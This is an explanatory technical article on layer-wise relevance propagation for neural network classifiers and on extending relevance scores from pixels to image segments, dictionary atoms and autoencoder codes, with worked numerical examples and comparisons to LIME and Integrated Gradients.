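# Layer-wise relevance propagation for image segments and dictionary atoms

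## What is relevance propagation, and why score anything other than pixels?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains a single output of a neural network. It takes the score that the network computed for one class, such as "rooster", and divides it among the neurons of the layer below. It then divides each neuron's share among the neurons one layer further down, and so on until every pixel of the image holds a part of the score, called the pixel's relevance. Plotted as colours over the image, the relevances form a heat map. Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced the method in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015). Researchers still use it. For example, Higgs, Jones and colleagues ran it on a network that forecasts a chaotic system of three equations in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026).

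The same arithmetic that assigns shares of the score to pixels can assign them to larger or more abstract units, such as regions of the image or patterns from a learned dictionary. The choice of unit changes what a reader can learn from the result.

### The rule and conservation

LRP is an attribution method. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define attribution as decomposing one prediction into a contribution from each input feature. They distinguish it from explanation, which also includes examples, rules and counterfactuals.

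The output of a linear model, $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$, is easy to decompose. Feature $i$ contributes $R_i = w_i x_i$, and the contributions sum to $f(x) - b$. *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Samek, Arras and colleagues, starts from these contributions and contrasts them with sensitivity, which is the weight $w_i$ alone. Sensitivity measures how much the output changes per unit change in the feature, and in a linear model it is the same for every image. The contribution $w_i x_i$ also depends on the image, and its sign shows whether the feature counts for or against the class.

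A deep network is not a weighted sum, but each of its neurons begins with one. Neuron $j$ takes the activations $x_i$ of the neurons below it, multiplies each by a weight $w_{ij}$, adds the products and applies a nonlinear function to the total. Write $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$ for the contribution of neuron $i$ to neuron $j$. If neuron $j$ already holds relevance $R_j$, LRP divides it in proportion to the contributions:

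$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

The fraction is the share of $R_j$ that goes to neuron $i$, and the outer sum collects what neuron $i$ gets from all the neurons it feeds. The shares of each $R_j$ add up to one, so no layer gains or loses relevance in total:

$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_j R_j = \sum_i R_i = \dots$$

This property, called conservation, holds exactly only when neurons have no bias terms. A bias adds to a neuron's output without coming from any neuron below, so it absorbs some of the relevance.

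A small example network has three inputs with the values 1, 2 and 1, two hidden neurons A and B, one output and no biases. The weights into A are 2, 1 and −1, so the inputs contribute 2, 2 and −1, and A has the value 3. The weights into B are 0, 1 and 2, so the inputs contribute 0, 2 and 2, and B has the value 4. The output neuron weights A by 2 and B by 1, which gives a score of 6 + 4 = 10. Going backwards, A gets relevance 6 and B gets 4, their contributions to the score. A's 6 splits among the inputs in the proportions 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3, which gives 4, 4 and −2. B's 4 splits into 0, 2 and 2. The inputs' total relevances are 4, 6 and 0, which still add up to 10.

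The third input scores zero because it works against the class through A and in favour of it through B, and the two effects cancel. Setting that input to zero would leave the output at 10, because A would rise to 4 and B would fall to 2.

Conservation alone does not make an explanation good. Bach and colleagues give a counterexample in which each input of a linear classifier gets a share of the score in proportion to the absolute value of its contribution. The shares sum to the score, but they all have the same sign, so when the score is positive, even inputs that lowered it appear to support the class. For this reason, the 2015 paper presents LRP as a set of constraints that many algorithms can satisfy, and several propagation rules now share the name.

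### The main propagation rules

The table gives four of them, with formulas from *EVO-LRP* (2025) and the chapter by Samek and colleagues. Here $z_j$ is short for $\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}$, and the superscripts + and − mark the positive and negative parts of a number. The last two columns apply each rule to the lower layer of the small network above, with A and B still holding 6 and 4.

| Rule | Share of $R_j$ that goes to input $i$ | What it does | Relevance of the three inputs | Total |
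|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | $\dfrac{z_{ij}}{z_j}$ | Divides in plain proportion | 4, 6, 0 | 10 |
| LRP-ε (ε = 1) | $\dfrac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}$ | Absorbs relevance where contributions are weak or nearly cancel | 3, 4.6, 0.1 | 7.7 |
| LRP-γ (γ = 1) | $\dfrac{x_i (w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} (w_{i'j} + \gamma w_{i'j}^+)}$ | Boosts positive weights | 3.43, 5.43, 1.14 | 10 |
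| LRP-αβ (α = 1, β = 0) | $\alpha \dfrac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^+} - \beta \dfrac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^-}$ | Divides positive and negative contributions separately | 3, 5, 2 | 10 |

When the contributions to a neuron nearly cancel, the denominator of LRP-0 approaches zero and the shares can grow without bound. The epsilon rule prevents this by adding a small constant to the denominator, but some relevance is lost. The table uses an exaggerated value of 1 to make the effect easy to see; Higgs and colleagues used 0.1 and considered that relatively large.

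The gamma rule and the alpha-beta rule both favour positive evidence. As γ grows, LRP-γ approaches LRP-αβ with α = 1 and β = 0, a limit that *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) lists as a known result. In the example, the third input's relevance rises from 0 through 1.14 to 2 as its negative contribution through A drops out. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) classifies the rules by whether their shares sum to one. The shares do under LRP-γ, do under LRP-αβ if α − β = 1, and do not under LRP-ε. The original 2015 paper writes the alpha-beta rule with a plus sign and requires α + β = 1, so a β of 1 in recent work corresponds to −1 in the original notation.

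Practitioners usually mix the rules. Samek and colleagues recommend LRP-0 only for the very top of a network, LRP-ε for the fully connected layers, and LRP-γ or LRP-αβ for the convolutional layers beneath them. The choice can change the relevance map considerably, and Higgs and colleagues treat it as a design decision to be justified each time.

### What a pixel map leaves to the reader

A relevance map assigns a number to each pixel, but readers rarely want to know about individual pixels. For example, in their 2015 paper, Bach and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and found that the blank area at the top of the digit had strong positive relevance for the class "4" and negative relevance for the class "9". They interpreted this to mean that a 4 is open at the top and a 9 is closed. The map shows only the relevance of the blank pixels, so they had to infer the role of openness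 from their knowledge of how people write digits.

The relevance maps for photographs in that paper also had to be interpreted. The paper suggests that high relevance on cats reflects a response to the texture of fur, and supports this guess with false responses on wood and plaster of similar texture and colour. The guess is sensible, but it infers a property from coloured pixels, and another viewer of the same map might have thought of the cat's outline or its colour.

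Apicella, Giugliano and colleagues (2020), in *A general approach to compute the relevance of middle-level input features*, call this a "significant interpretive burden" on the user, who must work out which perceptually salient part or property of the image the relevant pixels stand for. Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026) make a similar complaint in *MorphoSHAP*, arguing that attribution maps show where the evidence lies but give little information about what kind of structure carries it. Their method scores connected shapes labelled by size and geometry, such as a large elongated structure or a small circle. It uses Shapley values rather than LRP. A unit's Shapley value is the change in the model's output from adding that unit, averaged over all combinations of the other units. Participants in a user study preferred these explanations to standard ones, which gives the complaint some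 support, although people may prefer an explanation that they misread.

Larger units also have faults, and Prabhakaran and colleagues list several. Segmentation algorithms may split one structure in two or merge several into one, and the borders of regular square patches follow a grid unrelated to the picture. Larger units may also miss evidence outside the object, such as the empty space that was decisive in the digit example. Bach and colleagues declined to judge their heat maps against outlines of the digits because a classifier can legitimately rely on what lies outside the object. A set of units made up only of object parts could not represent the gap at the top of a 4. A pixel map doesn't require choosing such a set, which is an advantage when nobody yet knows what the model has learned.

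### Segments, atoms, codes and decoders

Two kinds of larger unit recur in the literature on LRP. The first is the segment, or superpixel, which is a connected region of one image. A segmentation algorithm produces segments by grouping neighbouring pixels that are similar, for example in colour. The segments do not overlap and together cover the image, so adding them up restores it.

A dictionary atom is a pattern that many images can share. Sparse dictionary learning starts from a collection of examples, arranged as the columns of a matrix $X$, and looks for a set of patterns $V$ and a table of weights $U$ whose product comes close to $X$:

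$$\min_{V,U}\; \lVert X - VU \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k \Omega_V(v_k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Omega_U(u_j) < \tau \;\text{ for every example } j$$

The columns $v_k$ of $V$ are the atoms. The terms $\Omega_V$ and $\Omega_U$ penalise or limit complexity, which favours atoms that cover a small part of the image and weights that are mostly zero. In a dictionary learned from pictures of clothes, one atom may resemble a long sleeve and another the sole of a shoe, and each picture uses only a few atoms.

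An input's code, written $u$, is the list of weights used to rebuild it. An encoder is any procedure that finds the code, and a decoder is the function that turns the code back into an input. With a dictionary, the decoder computes $Vu$, and the residual, $x - Vu$, is the part of the input that it fails to rebuild. Segments fit the same scheme, since each segment is a pattern with weight 1 in the code and the residual is zero. The most important difference for a reader is that atoms stay the same across images, whereas segment 12 of one photograph has no counterpart in another.

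### Visual words came before pixels

The 2015 paper that introduced LRP already gave relevance to units larger than a pixel. Half of the paper covers neural networks, and the other half covers bag-of-words classifiers, which were still popular for image recognition at the time. In those classifiers, relevance passed through two sets of larger units before reaching the pixels.

A bag-of-words classifier summarises the edges or colours in each of many small overlapping image regions as a list of numbers called a descriptor. It compares the descriptors with a fixed vocabulary of "visual words", which in the simplest case are typical descriptors found by clustering during training. It then records how strongly each visual word occurs in the whole image, and a support vector machine scores that record by measuring its similarity to stored training examples.

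Bach and colleagues ran this pipeline backwards. They first divided the score among the visual words. If the similarity measure is itself a sum over the words, the division is exact, and otherwise they approximated it with a first-order Taylor expansion. Next they passed the relevance $R_d$ of each visual word $d$ to the local descriptors. Where $m_d(l)$ is the strength with which descriptor $l$ evokes word $d$, the descriptor receives

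$$R_l = \sum_d R_d\, \frac{m_d(l)}{\sum_{l'} m_d(l')}$$

This is the proportional rule again, with descriptors in place of neurons. A word that does not occur in the image can still affect the score, because its absence makes the image more or less similar to the training examples. The method spreads the relevance of such words evenly over all the descriptors. It then divides each descriptor's relevance equally among the pixels of its region, and a pixel's relevance is the sum of its shares from all the regions that cover it.

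The resulting heat maps looked like pixel maps but carried information about regions. In an experiment on telling polygons from circles, the larger regions measured 36 pixels on a side, and pixels just outside a shape took on the colour of the shape next to them. In experiments on PASCAL VOC 2009 photographs, the vocabularies had 1,024 visual words for edge descriptors and 512 for colour descriptors. Each word had a relevance score at the intermediate stage, but the published figures don't show any of these scores.

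One variant in the paper comes even closer to later work. It represents each descriptor as a weighted sum of codebook elements, with a penalty that can favour sparse weights. Each dimension of the bag-of-words vector then corresponds to one codebook element, so the first step of the decomposition assigns relevance to dictionary atoms. However, these are atoms of descriptors, which a person cannot recognise as a sleeve or a nose, and the paper uses them only as an intermediate step towards scoring pixels. The paper also states that its methods do not involve segmentation.

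### Scoring units from outside the model

Methods that present larger units as the explanation itself did not use relevance propagation. The best known is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which was designed to work on any classifier. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argued that nobody can take in an explanation with hundreds or thousands of contributing features, so the variables in an explanation may have to differ from those the model uses.

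For images, LIME takes segments as its variables. An algorithm, by default one called Quickshift according to *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019), divides the picture into segments. LIME then makes many copies of the picture with a random selection of segments greyed out, runs the classifier on each copy and records the output. A vector $z'$ of ones and zeros notes which segments survived in the copy $z$. The last step fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from $z'$, giving more weight to copies that stay close to the original. *GLIME* (2023) condenses the procedure into one formula:

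$$w = \arg\min_v \; \mathbb{E}_{z'}\!\left[\pi(z')\,\bigl(f(z) - v^\top z'\bigr)^2\right] + \lambda \lVert v \rVert^2$$

Here $\pi$ is the closeness weight, and the coefficient $w_k$ is the score of segment $k$. The original version first selects a fixed number of segments (ten in one of its image examples) and then fits coefficients only for those.

A LIME score summarises how the classifier behaves on a set of damaged copies of the picture, while an LRP score comes from a single backward pass on the intact picture. LIME has the great practical advantage of needing no access to weights or activations, but it takes more computation, and its result may depend on which copies are sampled. Ribeiro and colleagues reported in 2016 that LIME took about ten minutes per explanation for Google's Inception network, while Samek and colleagues reported that LRP could produce hundreds of explanations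 per second on graphics processors. These figures are not directly comparable, but they indicate the difference in speed.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two other limits. First, if the model is strongly nonlinear even close to the image, no linear fit will be faithful to it. Second, the chosen units cannot explain some of a model's behaviour. For example, the presence or absence of segments cannot explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", since every segment is sepia. The second limit applies to any method with fixed units, including LRP.

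A group at the University of Naples Federico II raised a different objection to segments. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2020), in *Middle-Level Features for the Explanation of Classification Systems by Sparse Dictionary Methods*, pointed out that each image yields its own set of segments, which makes it hard to compare the explanations of two images. They proposed dictionary atoms instead, with a method called Explanation-Maximization. It looks for a code $h$ with no negative entries that satisfies three demands at once: the classifier should assign the picture rebuilt from the code to the class in question with high probability, the rebuilt picture should resemble the original, and the code should use few atoms. In symbols,

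$$h^* = \arg\max_{h \ge 0}\; \log \Pr(\hat c \mid Vh) - \lambda_1 \lVert Vh - x \rVert^2 + \lambda_2 S(h)$$

where $\hat c$ is the class and $S$ measures sparsity. (The paper prints a plus sign before the distance term, but its description of the term as one that keeps the reconstruction close to the input requires a minus.) The search starts from a random code, improves it by gradient ascent and after each step projects it back onto sparse, non-negative codes. The atoms with the largest weights in $h^*$ are the explanation.

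Apicella and colleagues tried this on a small convolutional network, LeNet-5, which correctly classified 98.86% of handwritten digits and 91.43% of small pictures of clothing. They learned 200 atoms for each dataset, many of which looked alike, and used clustering to choose 25 representatives. The method selected atoms showing a vertical and a horizontal stroke for a "4", and atoms showing long sleeves and a body for a jumper.

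Running the search for a class the network had not chosen produced a contrastive explanation. To explain why the 4 was not a 9, the method returned atoms that would close the top of the digit. These atoms show as a shape what viewers of the 2015 heat map had to infer from blank pixels. With a much less sparse dictionary, however, no atoms stood out from the rest, so none could be selected for an explanation.

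Their paper describes the classifier as a black box, which is slightly inaccurate because gradient ascent needs the derivative of the classifier's output, whether from the network itself or from repeated queries. A more serious problem is that Explanation-Maximization finds a combination of atoms whose rebuilt picture would score highly with the classifier. The classifier made its decision from the original picture and may have relied on other features.

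In their follow-up paper, Apicella and colleagues conceded the point and said it also applied to LIME. A classifier might recognise a background detail from its training data, but neither method guarantees that the explanation will include it. LRP traces the computation that produced the classifier's score, but it assigns relevance only as far back as the pixels. They proposed placing the decoder in front of the classifier so that relevance could propagate one step further, from the pixels to the code.

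## How does one extra layer carry relevance from pixels to larger units?

Adding the decoder to the classifier as an extra first layer makes the code the input, so LRP assigns each unit in the code a share of the score. Apicella and colleagues published this method in 2020 as Middle-Level Feature Relevance.

The method requires a way to encode the input in the chosen units and decode it again. It also requires that LRP work on both the decoder and the classifier. The second requirement rules out closed models.

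### Building the decoder

For a dictionary, the decoder is a single layer of neurons with no nonlinear function. It has one input for each atom and one output neuron for each pixel. The weight from atom $k$ to pixel $i$ is $V_{ik}$, the value of the atom at that pixel, and the bias of output neuron $i$ is the residual $r_i$. Given the code $u$, the layer computes

$$x_i = \sum_k V_{ik} u_k + r_i$$

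which is exactly the original picture. Every activation in the classifier therefore stays as it was, and so does the score.

The residual ties the explanation to the classifier's actual prediction. Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, point out that a picture rebuilt without the residual can change both the prediction and how the model arrives at it. Their method, DictXAI, has the same structure as the 2020 method of Apicella and colleagues, which the 2026 paper does not cite. Apicella and colleagues treat the residual as a bias, which absorbs relevance without appearing in the explanation, whereas DictXAI treats it as an additional atom with a fixed weight of 1, so it receives a score like any other atom.

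The code itself can come from any suitable procedure. Schnake and colleagues solve a small optimisation problem for each input, with the dictionary held fixed:

$$\min_u \; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert Vu - x \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k |u_k|$$

They prefer this to a trained encoder, which has limited capacity and may fail on unfamiliar inputs. In either case, LRP stops at the code, so the explanation does not cover how the code was computed.

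Segments need no optimisation because every weight in their code is 1. Each column of $V$ is a copy of the picture with everything outside one segment set to zero, so each picture needs a new decoder.

### The relevance of a unit

Suppose LRP has already run through the classifier, so that each pixel $i$ holds relevance $R_i$. Atom $k$ contributes $V_{ik} u_k$ to pixel $i$, and all the contributions to that pixel, including the residual, add up to $x_i$. LRP-0, the plain proportional rule, therefore gives atom $k$ the fraction $V_{ik} u_k / x_i$ of the pixel's relevance. Adding up over the pixels gives the atom's score:

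$$R_k = \sum_i \frac{V_{ik} u_k}{x_i} R_i = u_k \sum_i V_{ik}\, c_i \qquad \text{with} \qquad c_i = \frac{R_i}{x_i}$$

Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, call $c$ the context vector and interpret it as the model's response to a small change in the values at that layer. A unit's relevance is then its weight in this input multiplied by the model's response to its pattern, so a unit with zero weight always has zero relevance. Relevance can be negative because the model responds negatively to the pattern or because the pattern has a negative weight.

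The residual's share follows in the same way, as $R_{\text{res}} = \sum_i r_i c_i$. To check conservation, add everything up and swap the order of the sums:

$$\sum_k R_k + R_{\text{res}} = \sum_i c_i \Bigl(\sum_k V_{ik} u_k + r_i\Bigr) = \sum_i c_i x_i = \sum_i R_i$$

The relevance of the units and the residual adds up to exactly the total relevance of the pixels. *HiLRP* (2026), which adapts LRP to vision transformers, uses the same swap to prove that relevance is conserved in any layer that divides it in proportion to contributions, except for bias and stabiliser terms. The decoder does not recover relevance that biases inside the classifier have already absorbed.

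### A four-pixel example

For example, suppose a linear model $f(x) = w \cdot x$ has weights $w = (1, -1, 2, 1)$ and its input is a four-pixel image, $x = (2, 1, 3, 1)$. The pixel relevances are the products $w_i x_i$, which are 2, −1, 6 and 1, and they sum to the score, 8. Dividing each relevance by its pixel value gives the weights, so the context vector of a linear model is $w$.

With a dictionary of two atoms, $v_1 = (1, 0, 1, 0)$ and $v_2 = (0, 1, 1, 0)$, the closest approximation to the picture uses weights 2 and 1. It equals $(2, 1, 3, 0)$ and leaves a residual of $(0, 0, 0, 1)$.

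| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value $x_i$ | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | |
| Context $c_i$ | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 | |
| Pixel relevance $R_i$ | 2 | −1 | 6 | 1 | 8 |
| Part that goes to atom 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Part that goes to atom 2 | 0 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Part that goes to the residual | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Both atoms cover pixel 3. Atom 1 supplies 2 of the pixel's 3 units of brightness, so it takes 4 of the pixel's 6 units of relevance, and atom 2 takes the other 2. The formula gives the same totals more quickly. The model's response to the first pattern is $1 + 2 = 3$, and multiplying by the weight 2 gives 6. Its response to the second is $-1 + 2 = 1$, and multiplying by the weight 1 gives 1. Without the residual, the model would have received a picture that scores 7, and the explanation would have applied to that picture.

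The three bottom rows of the table also show where in the picture each unit's relevance comes from. Chormai and colleagues call this kind of breakdown a joint pixel-concept explanation. The calculation already produces this breakdown when the units lie in the input, but units inside the network each need a further backward pass, according to Schnake and colleagues' comparison of computational requirements.

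### A change of coordinates

Gradient × Input is an attribution method that multiplies each input value by the derivative of the output with respect to it. It gives the same result as LRP-0 in networks of ReLU neurons, which output their total when it is positive and zero otherwise. To see why, divide the LRP-0 rule by $x_i$:

$$c_i = \sum_j w_{ij} \frac{R_j}{z_j} = \sum_{j \text{ active}} w_{ij}\, c_j$$

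The second step holds because an active ReLU neuron outputs its total $z_j$, including any bias, so $R_j / z_j$ is the neuron's context value. An inactive neuron has no relevance. This is the chain rule applied layer by layer, so $c_i = \partial f / \partial x_i$.

With the decoder in front, the model becomes a function of the code, $g(u) = f(Vu + r)$. The chain rule gives its derivative with respect to $u_k$ as $\sum_i V_{ik}\, \partial f / \partial x_i$, so that

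$$R_k = u_k \frac{\partial g}{\partial u_k}$$

This is Gradient × Input applied to the code instead of the pixels. The model and the input stay the same, and only the coordinates describing the input change. Other propagation rules replace the gradient with a different context vector, but the step from pixels to units keeps the same form.

Other researchers have used the same change of coordinates without LRP. In *Transformation Importance with Applications to Cosmology* (2020), Singh, Ha and colleagues asked which spatial frequencies a network used to estimate the density of matter in the universe. They placed the inverse of a transform in front of the network and applied an existing attribution method to the combination. They mentioned sparse dictionaries as a possible transform and warned in a footnote that an imperfectly invertible transform may need a residual. *One Wave To Explain Them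 All* (2024) applies the chain rule in the same way to wavelets, which are patterns limited in both position and scale.

The choice of attribution method still matters after a change of coordinates. Singh and colleagues simulated 500 datasets in which a single frequency determined the class, and compared four attribution methods, not including LRP, in the same frequency coordinates. Contextual decomposition, the method they favoured, failed to pick out that frequency in 0.4% of cases, while the three better-known methods failed in 3.6% to 4.2%.

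The extra step takes little computation. Once the pixel relevances are computed, $c$ is known, and each unit's score needs only one multiplication per pixel and a sum. Atoms with zero weight can be skipped. In an application to heart recordings, Schnake and colleagues used a dictionary of 300,000 waveforms but allowed at most 150 non-zero weights per recording, so at most 150 waveforms needed a score. Getting the units usually takes more computation than scoring them. Apicella and colleagues tested their dictionaries on a small collection of face photographs because learning a dictionary from a large dataset can be very computationally demanding.

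The extra layer takes little compute, but its unit scores get all their information about the model from the context vector. If the pixel relevances are misleading, the unit scores will be too.

### Pixels close to zero

Under LRP-0, LRP-ε and LRP-γ, the definition $c_i = R_i / x_i$ is mostly safe even for pixels whose value is zero or nearly zero. These rules compute a pixel's relevance as its value multiplied by a sum over the neurons it feeds. That sum is the context value $c_i$, and it stays finite when the pixel is zero, so a program that keeps the sum never has to divide by $x_i$.

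A program that starts from a finished relevance map has to divide. Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, define 0/0 as 0 and add a small constant to the denominator. Schnake and colleagues also define 0/0 as 0. This convention doesn't affect conservation, since a pixel with value zero has no relevance to pass on, but it can change individual scores.

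Suppose pixel 4 of the example is 0 because a third atom adds 1 there and the residual subtracts 1. The pixel's true context value is still 1, so the atom should get +1 from this pixel and the residual −1. Under the convention, both get 0. The total is the same either way, but removing the atom would change pixel 4, and with it the score, so +1 and −1 are the better values.

As a remedy, Schnake and colleagues suggest merging the decoder with the classifier's first layer. Both are linear, so they combine into one layer whose weight from unit $k$ to neuron $j$ is $\sum_i V_{ik} w_{ij}$. Relevance then goes directly from the first hidden layer to the units, without passing through the pixels. Under LRP-0, this gives the formula above with the true context values. Merging also makes LRP-γ available for the step to the units, and they recommend it for stability. With this rule, the scores differ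 from those of the two-layer version because it boosts the positive weights of the merged layer instead of the original one.

The $z^{\mathcal{B}}$ rule, which some practitioners use for the pixel layer, does cause a problem. It takes account of the lowest and highest values a pixel can have, $l_i$ and $h_i$, by dividing relevance in proportion to $x_i w_{ij} - l_i w_{ij}^+ - h_i w_{ij}^-$. This quantity is generally not zero when $x_i$ is, so a pixel with value zero can receive relevance that cannot be divided among the units in proportion to their contributions. Chormai and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring that a neuron with zero activation has zero relevance.

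A related worry is that a small change in the input could greatly change the derivative with respect to an atom's weight. Schnake and colleagues prove that if the model's gradient changes by at most $L$ times the change in the input, then this derivative changes by at most $L \lVert v_k \rVert$ times the change in the input, where $\lVert v_k \rVert$ is the atom's length. The assumption is strong because the gradient of a ReLU network jumps whenever a neuron switches on or off, so the guarantee covers such a network only between switches.

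### Virtual layers

Vielhaben and colleagues came to the same arithmetic from the study of sound and heart recordings, in which a single time point means little to a listener or a doctor. They add two layers to a trained network. The first applies an invertible transform $T$ to the input, and the second undoes it:

$$f(x) = f\bigl(T^{-1}(T(x))\bigr)$$

The output cannot change, so the network needs no retraining, and the transformed values now form a layer to which LRP can assign relevance. They call the pair a virtual inspection layer. In the terms used above, $T(x)$ is the code, $T^{-1}$ is the decoder, and there is no residual. If $T$ is linear, the formula for $R_k$ applies unchanged. For the Fourier transform, their main case, the units are frequencies. *CENDRe* (2026), which extracts concepts from models of time series, also inserts such a pair, for attribution only.

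A virtual layer can also go between two hidden layers. Chormai and colleagues put one there that rotates the activations $a$ into a new set of axes and back. The axes are the columns of an orthogonal matrix $U$, which means that they have length one and stand at right angles to each other, so the transpose of $U$ undoes the rotation. They group the columns into blocks $U_k$, one for each concept, and the relevance of a block is

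$$R_k = (U_k^\top a)^\top (U_k^\top c)$$

For a block with a single column, $U_k^\top a$ is the unit's weight and $U_k^\top c$ is the model's response to the unit's pattern, so this is the same formula. The three constructions have different requirements for the units.

| | Invertible transform | Orthogonal basis | Dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed by | Vielhaben and colleagues | Chormai and colleagues | Apicella and colleagues, Schnake and colleagues |
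| Number of units | Set by the transform | At most the number of neurons in the layer | Any |
| Code | Follows from the transform | Follows from the basis | Chosen by optimisation; several codes may fit |
| Residual | None | None | Usually present |
| Unit relevances add up to | The input's total | The layer's total | The input's total minus the residual's share |

A dictionary offers the most freedom. Schnake and colleagues object that fixed transforms cannot accommodate an expert's own patterns or heavily overlapping atoms. However, dictionary users have to handle a residual and a code that depends on the method used to find it.

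If the context vector points in the same direction as the activations, no neuron counts against the class, and an orthogonal basis also guarantees that no unit does. Chormai and colleagues note that this guarantee is lost when the units are not orthogonal. For example, suppose two neurons have activations $(1, 2)$ and the context vector is also $(1, 2)$, so their relevances are 1 and 4. The patterns $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ rebuild the activations with weights −1 and 2, and their scores are −1 and 6. The total is still 5, but one unit now appears to be evidence against the class. A negative score for an atom may therefore reflect overlap between atoms, even when no neuron counts against the class.

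### Any autoencoder, any relevance method

The step to the units needs relevances of the form $R_i = x_i c_i$. LRP supplies them, and Chormai and colleagues show that Integrated Gradients does too when its reference input is all zeros. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from the reference input to the actual one, and this average serves as the context vector. Shapley values do not have this form, so Chormai and colleagues compute them for the neurons and use LRP only for the last step. *Time series saliency maps* (Kechris, Dan and Atienza, 2025) extends Integrated Gradients to any invertible, differentiable transform, including those that produce complex numbers. The scores still add up to the difference between the outputs for the actual and the reference input.

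Apicella, Giugliano and colleagues (2021), in *Exploiting auto-encoders and segmentation methods for middle-level explanations of image classification systems*, made their own construction general in both respects. It accepts any autoencoder, which is an encoder and a decoder built as a pair, and any method that produces a relevance map and works on both the decoder and the classifier:

1. Run the classifier $M$ on the input $x$ and record its output $y$.
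2. Build an autoencoder with encoder $E$ and decoder $D$.
3. Encode the input as $h = E(x)$.
4. Compute the residual $r = x - D(h)$.
5. Join the parts into one model, $M(D(h) + r)$, whose output for this code is again $y$.
6. Run the relevance method on the joined model, from $y$ back to $h$.

The fourth step is easy to implement wrongly, because the published algorithm writes the residual $r$ as a function of the code $h$. Taken literally, this would make $D(h) + r$ equal $x$ for every code, so the output would not depend on the code and every gradient would be zero. The detailed versions in the same paper avoid this by computing the residual once and storing it as a constant.

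Apicella and colleagues' most ambitious test used a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress pictures into a few numbers, called latent variables, and to generate pictures from them. The decoder has several nonlinear layers, so no single matrix $V$ describes it. LRP has to pass relevance back through each layer in turn, and the decoder's biases may absorb some of it. They encoded portraits in ten latent variables and explained a network that classified the portraits as male or female. When they varied the two most relevant variables and generated new pictures, the hair seemed to change in length and style. This was a judgement by eye, but the example shows a kind of unit that no segment could represent, since hair length is not a region of the picture.

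LRP multiplies by an atom's weight or a latent variable's value, which suits atoms better than latent variables. An atom with a weight of zero is absent, so a relevance of zero is reasonable. But training a variational autoencoder pulls the latent variables towards a distribution centred on zero, so a value of zero usually stands for something typical, such as hair of average length. A portrait with average hair would then get a relevance of zero for that variable, even if the classifier relied heavily on it.

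## What does a segment's score mean?

Under LRP, a segment's score is the sum of its pixels' relevances, because each column of $V$ in the segment decoder is the picture masked to one region and every value in the code is 1.

Suppose pixel $i$ lies in segment $k$. Then $V_{ik} = x_i$, and the other columns have a zero at that pixel because the segments do not overlap. Segment $k$ is the only unit that contributes to the pixel. A rule that divides relevance in proportion to contributions, with shares that sum to one, must give the only contributor everything. Each pixel passes its whole relevance to its own segment, so

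$$R_k = \sum_{i \in k} R_i$$

The general formula gives the same result, since $u_k V_{ik} c_i = x_i c_i = R_i$ inside the segment and zero outside it. The proof holds for any classifier and any choice of rules inside it, as long as the decoder's rule conserves relevance. LRP-ε loses a little relevance there, and LRP-αβ can be far from conserving it.

A program can therefore score each segment by running LRP down to the pixels and adding up the heat map values inside that segment, without building the decoder.

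### A pooled pixel map

Pooling relevances by segment makes a heat map easier to read. A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixel relevances, while a segmentation may have twenty regions, few enough for a reader to rank and name.

Pooling cannot add information about the model, because the pixel map determines the segment scores. Many different pixel maps give the same segment scores. The segmentation algorithm outlines the regions using the colours in the picture, without using the classifier. *XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) pools Integrated Gradients over regions, and Sarpong and Commey likewise hold that this improves readability without changing the underlying attribution.

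In 2020, Apicella and colleagues showed the three highest-scoring segments for each of several photographs. In one photograph, which contained people as well as a Bedlington terrier, the segments highlighted the dog's face, as did the ordinary LRP heat map. The segment scores are sums over that same heat map, so the agreement is not independent support.

### Cancellation, size and boundaries

The four pixels in the earlier example have relevances 2, −1, 6 and 1. The table shows two ways to divide them into two segments.

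| Segmentation | Segment | Pixel relevances | Sum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | {1, 2} | 2, −1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| First | {3, 4} | 6, 1 | 7 | 3.5 |
| Second | {1} | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | {2, 3, 4} | −1, 6, 1 | 6 | 2 |

In the first segmentation, pixel 2 cancels half of the evidence from pixel 1. A segment with relevances of 100 and −99 would also score 1. A score near zero can therefore mean that the model made little use of the segment, or that the segment contains strong evidence both for and against the output. Reporting the positive and negative sums separately, here 2 and −1, would distinguish the two cases.

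The second segmentation moves one pixel across the boundary. The model, the picture and the pixel relevances stay the same, but the score of the segment containing pixel 1 doubles.

Summing also favours large segments. The segment {2, 3, 4} has a sum of 6 and {1} has a sum of 2, although both average 2 per pixel. The mean can favour tiny segments, ranking one with a single strong pixel above a whole object. Means also do not add up to the model's score. The sum is better for measuring how much of the score came from a region, while the mean is better for finding where the evidence is most concentrated.

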